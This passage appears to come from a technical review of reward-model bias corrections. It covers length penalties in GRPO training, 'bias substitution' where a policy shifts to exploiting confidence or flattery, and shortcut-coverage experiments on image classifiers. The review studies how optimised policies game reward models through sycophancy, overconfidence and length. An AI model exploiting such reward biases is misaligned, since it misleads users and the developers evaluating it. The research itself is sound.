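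Removing a length bias can also raise confidence when the two are uncorrelated, if the strength of selection is fixed. Suppose best-of-16 selection uses a score that gives equal weight to three unrelated features: quality, length and confidence. The winning answer is on average about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean on each. If length is removed from the score, the winner averages about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on both quality and confidence. Quality rises as much as confidence does, so a policy can improve even while it exploits a remaining bias more.

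Subtraction can also change the spread of the scores, which affects how hard the policy optimises. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the root-mean-square score grows from 1.12 to 1.41 because the length term had been partly cancelling the other two. They recommend rescaling the corrected score to its original spread, so that a change in the policy's behaviour can't come from the scale alone.

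### The possible outcomes

Let $\pi$ be the policy optimised with the original score and $\pi'$ the one optimised with the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by the change in average true reward and by the off-target drift in each of the other spurious features:

$$\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R],\qquad \Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

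| True reward | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the correction subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality. To tell these causes apart, developers can vary the fraction of the correction they apply between 0 and 1. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than the original score, the full correction was too large.

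The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues compared two audit sets in a version of the model whose score includes the square of length. When the audit set's average length was 1.5 standard deviations below the reference policy's, the fitted reliance on length was −1.4 and the correction was a contaminated success. When the averages matched, the fitted reliance was 1.0 and the correction caused harmful substitution.

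Oddly, the classification counts drift in either direction. A length correction that also made answers more accurate and less flattering would be classed as only a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it. Measured drift is never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues treat any change within the statistical noise as zero. A large enough experiment could therefore detect trivial drift in almost any correction. In practice, the size and direction of the drift matter more than the label.

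### What a fixed test set cannot show

The first of the two theorems shows that the same reward model, with the same correction and the same scores on the audit distribution, can produce a success, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. These scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, correlation with true reward and calibration, including the multicalibration error of the previous section. The result holds even if the audit records the true reward of every answer.

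The proof needs only four cases. The score is again the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. Only the correlations among the reference policy's own answers differ. With $\beta=1$ and the length bonus removed, the formula for the policy's averages gives these results:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
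|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set does not contain these correlations, so any quantity computed from it is the same in every row. In the harmful substitution row, confidence falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. Changing the length–confidence correlation in that row to −0.5 gives the earlier example, where confidence rises, and the proof still holds.

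The theorem shows that substitution can go undetected, but it doesn't estimate how often substitution happens. It applies only when the audit answers come from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, developers can weight each answer by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, normalised within each prompt, to estimate the optimised policy's averages without training it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

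Audit scores can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

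According to the second theorem, developers can always identify the outcome if they measure true reward and every spurious feature on a stated list in the answers of both optimised policies. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful as a guide to what to report. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two reference policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user).

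### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. The reward was

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

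where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and a token is a word or part of a word. They ran 600 training steps with penalties $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They used accuracy on these questions as a proxy for true reward, and used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. They measured sycophancy by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

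| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no significant change. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

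Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. The reward model certainly had other biases to exploit. They report that *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* audited the same model and found that it favoured 10 of 17 tested attributes that a stronger language model disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. However, that audit did not measure confidence.

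The evidence that a shift towards confidence caused the accuracy loss is weaker than the evidence for the loss itself. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 added points. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the policy's more confident answers earned higher scores, or whether it refused more questions. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way and raised confidence as a side effect. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

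The penalty was also cruder than a fitted correction. Lamparth and colleagues chose its size in advance, without estimating how many points the reward model added for length. If the penalty exceeded that bonus, the total reward favoured short answers, which is a new bias. The answer lengths suggest that this may have happened. Unpenalised training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, while training with the larger penalty left it 22 tokens shorter than at the start. With the smaller penalty, length ended roughly where it started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or near the range of noise. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the small number of seeds, but it is equally consistent with a moderate correction doing little harm.

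They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in existing data, using 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). If the same link holds in a policy's own answers, removing a length bonus would favour endorsement.

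This measurement depends on how sycophancy is defined. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the author was not reliably linked to the length of the full answer. In the abstract of their conference version, Lamparth and colleagues say that the link reverses direction when human and language-model judges disagree. They omit this claim from the fuller version and note there that neither of the two labels came from human annotators.

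### Two published corrections under best-of-64

A fitted correction is a fairer test than a flat penalty, and Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two of them. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length across many answers and subtracting it from the scores, which needs no retraining. The linear-probe method of Fein and colleagues finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, and removes it. Three of the researchers who did the re-test had also worked on the probe.

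Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt with a small language model and used each of five reward models to pick the best, with and without the corrections. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, they compared the picks by length-adjusted win rate, where 50% means no change. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they counted correct answers.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, curve | AlpacaEval win rate, probe | GSM8K change in points, curve | GSM8K change in points, probe |
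|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 48.7% | 46.2% | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval but left the four newer models favouring shorter answers within prompts. It significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K it left all five models favouring longer answers within prompts. The results probably differ because hard mathematics problems attract long answers with low scores. A curve fitted to the pooled answers would then add points for length, as if the reward model undervalued it.

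The probe, which compares long and short answers to the same prompt, did better. On AlpacaEval it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models and raised the win rate for four. Lamparth and colleagues count these four gains as evidence of higher true reward. But the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2%, the largest drop in the test.

These results support the claim that a correction can pass an audit and still fail under selection. They don't show that exploitation moved to another bias, because the re-test did not measure any other spurious features. Overcorrection could equally explain the losses. Most of the effects are also small, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that the adjusted win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length.

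Their test of the curve gave mixed results with one untuned setting, but the original experiments by Huang and colleagues also used one untuned setting and produced large gains. Training policies on the corrected scores instead of the original ones raised length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 percentage points for two versions of Llama-3-8B and about 7 for two versions of Gemma 2 9B.

### What thirty papers measured

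Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough to show a correction had succeeded by their definition. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these (the curve and the probe) comes from the re-test. Another twelve reported that the policy improved but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen either didn't measure how the correction affected the policy's true reward or didn't separate that effect from those of other changes. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers.

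The clearest failures came from crude methods. Singhal and colleagues (2024), for example, balanced the training data so that long answers were no longer preferred more often than short ones. On one dataset, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The twelve favourable works include one by Shen and colleagues, who trained a small companion model to learn the length bias and then discarded that model. The resulting policy gave shorter answers than an uncorrected one, and human judges preferred it 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

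The survey mainly documents missing measurements. A paper that did not measure confidence may have had no problem with it. Lamparth and colleagues reply that a single measure of quality can miss a loss elsewhere, as MMLU did in their experiment. This is a reason to doubt any single favourable result, but it would be surprising if all twelve hid a net loss.

### Correcting several features at once

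Developers might respond to substitution by subtracting every feature on the list. Lamparth and colleagues note that, for linear corrections to a fixed score, subtracting the features all at once gives the same result as subtracting them one at a time. The order can matter if developers use different types of correction for different features, or re-estimate the directions to remove after each step.

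Lamparth and colleagues accept that their recommendations extend to joint corrections, as long as developers test the optimised policy. Even then, a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", because the policy may have started exploiting a feature nobody measured. They also warn that subtracting linked features together, such as length and confidence, may remove real information about quality.

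In the three-feature example, correcting for length and confidence together can raise quality at a fixed divergence from the reference policy. Subtracting both stops confidence from rising, but at the same $\beta$ it lowers quality from 1.25 under the original score to 1.00. The corrected score also has fewer terms pushing the policy away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in this model is $c^{\top}\Sigma c/(2\beta^2)$, which is 1.25 for the original score, 1.00 with length subtracted and 0.50 with both subtracted. A developer could lower $\beta$ after each correction until the divergence was 1.25 again. Quality would then be 1.12 with length subtracted and 1.58 with both subtracted.

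At equal divergence, correcting one bias is worse than correcting none, and correcting both is best. No other score could achieve higher quality at that divergence, because quality is the only term left. This depends on the list of features being complete. If the reward model also favoured an unlisted fourth feature, the same calculation would apply, and the result would depend on that feature's weight and its correlations with the others.

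## The case that the outcome depends on how many shortcuts are covered

Researchers encountered incomplete corrections in image classifiers several years before Lamparth and colleagues described bias substitution. The image classifier experiments are easier to interpret than those on reward models because a picture has a correct label and the experimenter can choose which shortcuts to put in it. The results support a position between the two above. Correcting several shortcuts works once the remaining ones are weak compared with the real signal, but until then each correction can make some cases worse.

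### The Whac-A-Mole experiments of 2023

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on a city or country background, next to a city object such as a stop sign or a country object such as a cow. In the training set, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background. Only 0.25% of the training images, or about 20 out of 8,000, have both a background and an object that don't match the car. The test set contains every combination of car, background and object equally often.

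The table shows accuracy on images distributed like the training set, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both shortcuts mislead. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses each training image's group label to concentrate training on the group with the highest loss. CutMix is a general-purpose technique that pastes part of one training image into another.

| Training method | Shortcut labels used | Usual accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
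|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | none | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| GroupDRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

When GroupDRO had labels for only one shortcut, it nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but more than doubled the gap for the other. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole problem. Three other methods that use group labels showed the same pattern. With labels for both shortcuts, GroupDRO narrowed all three gaps, though its usual accuracy fell by six points.

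The last column of the table, which the paper discusses less, shows that accuracy on the hardest images, where both shortcuts mislead, improved in all eight runs with labels for a single shortcut. The gap for the unlabelled shortcut also widened in all eight, so fixing one shortcut made results worse on some easier images.

Some methods infer the groups from the mistakes of a partly trained model instead of using labels. That works badly here because the model learns the shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one such method, cut the background gap to 4.2 points when it used the model from the first pass, but the object gap grew to 24.7. With the model from the second pass, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object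 gap was 6.8.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. To test whether networks rely on it, they put a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Retraining the network's last layer on images with altered textures reduced its reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so that increase is only three pictures. Most of the other side effects on ImageNet were also small, and UrbanCars provides stronger evidence.

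The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of edited image, plus a component that sets how much weight each layer gets on a new image. The method requires knowing which types of shortcut exist, but not which images contain them. On UrbanCars it cut the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and usual accuracy was 96.7%. So even in 2023 the problem was solvable when developers knew all the shortcuts and could edit them.

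### A rule for which groups the classifier gets right

Alavi offers an explanation of this pattern in a model with one real feature, called the core, and $k$ shortcuts. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, both equally common, and an input is

$$X=(a\,Z_cY,\; b_1Z_1Y,\;\dots,\; b_kZ_kY).$$

Here $a$ and $b_j$ are the sizes of the features. Each $Z$ is $+1$ if its feature agrees with the label and $-1$ if it disagrees. The core feature agrees with probability $p$ and shortcut $j$ with probability $\rho_j$, independently of one another.

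Because the features are independent given the label, the best prediction comes from adding up the evidence from each. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ shifts the log-odds by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ towards the label it indicates. Alavi calls this amount the feature's salience, $s$. A feature that agrees with the label 73% of the time has a salience of 1.0, and one that agrees 82% of the time has a salience of 1.5.

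To cover a shortcut, developers edit every training example so that the shortcut appears at random. It then agrees with the label half the time, and its salience becomes $\log 1=0$. Take the group of inputs in which the core is right and a particular set of shortcuts misleads. The classifier gets this group right exactly when its margin is positive:

$$M=s_c+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{misleading}}}s_j .$$

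The same rule holds when the core and all uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label in the training data. Gradient descent then approaches the classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin, and a feature's salience is its squared size, $a^2$ or $b_j^2$. A large shortcut can therefore dominate even though the core alone would classify every training example correctly.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1.0, the background 1.5 and a watermark 1.2. The table gives the margin of each group.

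| Covered | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.7 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Background | +2.2 | +2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Watermark | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The lowest margin in any row is that of the group where every uncovered shortcut misleads, and it equals $s_c-\sum_{\text{uncovered}}s_j$. Covering another shortcut removes a term from that sum, so the lowest margin always rises. In the example, covering the background raises it from −1.7 to −0.2. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't fall as more shortcuts are covered.

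Other groups can get worse. In the group where only the watermark misleads, the background agrees with the label and adds 1.5 to the margin, so covering the background lowers the margin from +1.3 to −0.2. In general, covering a shortcut makes the model stop classifying a group correctly if the shortcut agreed with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

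The guarantee for the worst group does not ensure better accuracy. Before any correction, the classifier in the example fails on one of the four groups. After the background correction, it fails on two, and worst-group accuracy is still zero. The lowest margin has improved, but a developer who measured only accuracy would just see that the classifier now fails on another group.

For every group to come out right, the core must outweigh all the uncovered shortcuts combined:

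$$s_c>\sum_{\text{uncovered}}s_j .$$

In the example, this requires covering both shortcuts. If the watermark's salience had been 0.8 instead of 1.2, covering the background alone would have been enough. The smallest sufficient set always consists of the most salient shortcuts, so developers don't need a complete list if they can be confident that the missing shortcuts have low combined salience.

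When the core is unreliable, even full coverage lowers accuracy on data distributed like the training set. On such data, the uncorrected classifier in the example is right 87% of the time, because it combines three imperfect clues. With the background covered, it follows the watermark and is right 77% of the time. With both covered, it has only the core and is right 73% of the time.

### Tests with four shortcuts and with two

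Alavi tested the rule on real networks, starting with photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each image received four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a network from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, with five random seeds, and tested every network on all 16 groups.

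With no shortcuts covered, the network was 99.2% accurate on data like its training set and 0% accurate on the worst group. Covering all of them raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone. Adding one more shortcut to the covered set raised the worst group's margin in all 32 possible cases.

Covering a shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in groups where that shortcut had been helping and another, uncovered shortcut still pointed to the wrong answer. Across all steps and groups, 72.5% of the accuracies changed significantly, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

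Covering further shortcuts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where all the misleading ones were already covered, and most of the drop came when the last shortcut was covered. This contradicts the prediction that covering more shortcuts would do no harm in these groups because none of the remaining ones oppose the core. The prediction assumed that the core is always right within a group, but many of the small, blurry animals are hard to recognise, and the remaining shortcuts had been supplying the right answer for those images. A core that is hard to recognise may be the more realistic case for reward models, since quality is often harder to detect than length.

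Methods based on group labels did poorly in this experiment. GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a sample balanced across groups, reached 43.6%. With four independent shortcuts, all four mislead in about one image in 160,000, and the training set had only 8,000 images. These methods can't give more weight to combinations missing from the training set, but editing can create them.

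The other experiment used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the bird 95% of the time, and a translucent watermark matched the label 90% of the time. The network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, so it could recognise the birds well. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with nothing covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, 93.4% with the background covered and 98.2% with both covered.

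The side effects were in the predicted direction but much smaller than with the cats and dogs. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background misled. A plausible reason is that the core feature was stronger here, since a network that can recognise the bird relies less on shortcuts.

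Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated part of the 2023 comparison. Editing both shortcuts exactly brought worst-group accuracy to 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training, 80.5% for GroupDRO and 86.9% for DFR. The comparison gives editing an advantage, because the images were stored in layers that allowed perfect background and object swaps. Few real datasets allow such swaps, and text isn't stored in layers.

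### Edits that change the content

An edit should change the shortcut but not the content. When developers generate edits automatically, they need a validator, such as another model, to reject those that also changed the content. Suppose an edit meant to replace the background also replaces a land bird with a water bird, and the validator accepts it. The image keeps the label "land bird", which no longer matches the bird, while any uncovered shortcut, such as the watermark, still predicts the label. Training on such images teaches the network to rely on the watermark more than the bird.

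If a fraction $\delta$ of the edits are faulty in this way, the core agrees with the label less often, with probability $p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$. Its salience falls, while the saliences of the uncovered shortcuts stay the same. Every group still comes out right as long as

$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},$$

where $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Covering more shortcuts lowers $R$ and so raises the limit. For a core that is right 95% of the time and the background and watermark from the example, the training set can contain up to 20% faulty edits if the background is covered, and up to 50% if both shortcuts are.

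The limit can be far lower when the training data contain no exceptions to the uncovered shortcuts. A network that fits every example perfectly must also fit the label of any faulty edit, which it can do only by using the uncovered shortcuts. In a simulation by Alavi, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights prevented the collapse, because it stops the model from fitting every example exactly.

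In the bird experiment, when only the background was covered, making 5% of the edits faulty reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Full coverage tolerated more faulty edits, as predicted, but the predicted limits of 10% for background-only coverage and 50% for full coverage were too high. After seeing these results, Alavi extended the theory to account for the rarer class making up only 21% of the images. The revised limits of 3% and 21% matched the data better, though a correction made after the fact is weaker evidence than a prediction. In the cat and dog experiment, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit.

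A common addition to training, a penalty for giving different predictions on an image and its edited version, made the damage worse. If the edit has swapped the bird, the penalty teaches the network to give the same answer for two different birds. With full coverage and 10% faulty edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

The equivalent edit for a reward model is a rewrite that changes an answer's length or tone and keeps its preference label. A rewrite that shortens an answer by dropping a necessary caveat is faulty in the same way as a swapped bird, but it is harder to catch because the validator has to judge quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn.

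### When removing a shortcut costs accuracy

Accuracy can fall even if the core determines the label perfectly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models with more features than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data, and training picks the one with the smallest weights.

In a version of their simplest example, the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and a spurious feature $s=z_1+2z_2$ adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. The model uses the smallest weights that fit this example. Without $s$, these are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, because the example has no information about the effect of $z_2$. With $s$, they are 1 on $z_1$, 0 on $z_2$ and 1 on $s$. Since $s$ contains $2z_2$, this happens to give $z_2$ its correct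 total weight of 2, so removing $s$ would increase the error. If $s$ had been $z_1-2z_2$, removing it would have reduced the error.

Whether removal helps depends on how the spurious feature relates to the parts of the problem that the training data don't show. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the target doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In their experiments on celebrity photographs and toxic comments, removal lowered average accuracy, though it raised accuracy by up to 30% for some groups and lowered it by up to 7% for others. A training method that also uses unlabelled data recovered the average accuracy without making the model depend on the feature again.

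They also describe a different way the Whac-A-Mole effect can arise. Suppose that two spurious features and one core feature all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are $2/3$ on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other from $2/3$ to 1. In Alavi's logistic model, by contrast, the weight on an uncovered shortcut stays the same, and groups do worse only because the covered shortcut no longer helps them. The gaps that Li and colleagues measured are consistent with both explanations, since accuracy falls in both. The difference matters for a reward model because a larger weight on flattery means a larger reward for adding it.

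Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is sometimes proposed as a general remedy that doesn't require identifying each shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested several regularisation methods in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* In simulations, all of them worked when the shortcut was correlated only with measured causes of the outcome, but the standard penalties failed when it was correlated with unmeasured causes. An L1 penalty, which favours using few features, put all the weight on the shortcut because that one feature could replace two real ones. An L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights most, spread the weight over the shortcut and the real causes.

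Only the penalty scaled by each feature's causal effect kept working, but the researchers had given it nearly correct effects. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made the predictions worse. Length in a reward model resembles the difficult case because it correlates with unmeasured aspects of quality.

### Reducing several shortcuts without naming them

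Some methods try to reduce a model's reliance on many shortcuts without needing a list of them. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers in two stages. It first trains a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, on the theory that shortcuts produce overconfidence. It then trains a second model of the same design to learn from the first, while hiding a random 10% to 20% of the input positions that the second model attends to. The hiding is meant to stop the second model from relying on one small region, such as a watermark.

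| Test | Ordinary training | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| Images, misleading background | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Images, misleading watermark | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Images, both misleading | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap (HANS) | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Non-duplicate questions with similar wording (PAWS) | 23.2% | 54.6% |
| Duplicate questions with similar wording (PAWS) | 85.2% | 69.8% |

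All three image results improved, with almost no loss on ordinary images, so the method did not reduce reliance on one shortcut by increasing reliance on the other. The gains are modest compared with those from exact edits in Alavi's experiments, though the datasets differ. The last two rows show a familiar drawback. A model that treats similar wording as a sign of duplication gets most true duplicates right for the wrong reason, and it misses some of them when it relies less on wording. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as balanced, but the 15-point loss is larger than that of any of the three methods they compared it with.

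### From fixed groups to a policy that searches

Part of this theory does apply to reward models, namely the condition that the core must outweigh the uncovered shortcuts. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer, and all its remaining biases together are worth at most 0.9 points. A wrong answer can then never outscore a correct one, so best-of-N will pick a correct answer whenever the candidates include one, even though the biases remain.

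The phrase "at most" is a problem because Alavi's model assumes that a shortcut either agrees with the label or misleads, and that its contribution has a fixed size. A policy can produce more of a feature than any answer in the test set contained. If each flattering sentence earns 0.3 points, one can't make up for an error, but four can. Coverage that is sufficient for the answers in an audit may therefore not be enough for those the policy learns to write.

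A classifier has no influence over which images it receives. In UrbanCars, both shortcuts mislead in one training image out of 400, so a weakness on those images barely affects average accuracy. But if a reward model gives high scores to a similarly rare combination, such as a wrong answer that is both confident and flattering, a policy that finds it can produce it for every prompt. Accuracy on the worst group is therefore a better guide than average accuracy, but only if the tested groups include the combination that the policy finds.

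The guarantee for the worst group also does not extend to the policy's average true reward. In the earlier example with length, confidence and quality, subtracting the length bonus alone lowered average quality. Those features were correlated, whereas Alavi assumes that shortcuts are independent once the label is known.

The image experiments also rely on labels that stay correct after an edit. For example, a land bird is still a land bird when the background is changed to a lake. Developers who lengthen an answer and keep its preference label assume that the labeller would have made the same choice, but a labeller who likes long answers might not have.

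## Whether fitting the labels correctly removes the bias

A multicalibrated reward model reproduces its labellers' mistakes, because multicalibration theory uses the labels as its standard. The first disagreement is about this standard, since Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by true reward. How much multicalibration can help a reward model therefore depends on whether the bias comes from the labellers or from the model.

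### Bias in the labels and bias the model adds

If two answers are equally good but only one has a certain feature, a labeller who judged quality alone would choose the one with the feature half the time. The table uses invented figures, in percentage points, to separate the two kinds of bias.

| Feature | Labellers choose it | Reward model predicts | Bias in the labels | Bias the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
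| Flattery | 58% | 70% | +8 | +12 |
| Length | 60% | 60% | +10 | 0 |
| Jargon | 45% | 62% | −5 | +17 |

Correcting the average error in each of these groups removes the last column and leaves the one before it. For flattery, the prediction falls from 70% to 58%, which cuts the score bonus from 0.85 points to 0.32. With $\beta=0.5$, the original bonus multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one by 5.4, and the corrected bonus multiplies them by 1.9. The policy still learns to flatter, though much less. For length, the auditor finds nothing to correct.

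Ordinary preference data isn't enough to fill in such a table, because the longer answers in the data may also be better. Separating the effect of a feature from the effect of quality requires either an independent measure of quality or pairs that differ only in that feature.

### Which of the two is larger

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, following the method of Reber and colleagues. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority judgements with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset.

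On average, people slightly disliked the five features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36. The mismatch was worst for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, compared with about 15% for structure. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Language models prompted to act as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time.

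Part of this gap may arise because Bharadwaj and colleagues record only which answer the model scores higher, not by how much. Suppose people choose the list 65% of the time in every pair, and a reward model correctly predicts this. The model then scores the list higher in 100% of the pairs and looks far more biased than the people whose choices it predicts. This can't explain the results for vagueness and jargon, however. People should choose the answer that a calibrated model favours in at least half of cases, so the model shouldn't disagree with the majority in most pairs. Some of the disagreement could still reflect a difference between groups of people, since the judges in the experiment hadn't labelled the training data.

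There is also evidence of bias in the labels. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, labellers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also cite Singhal and colleagues, who found correlations between length and preference labels in existing datasets. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2024) as evidence that agreement with the user often correlates with the labels too.

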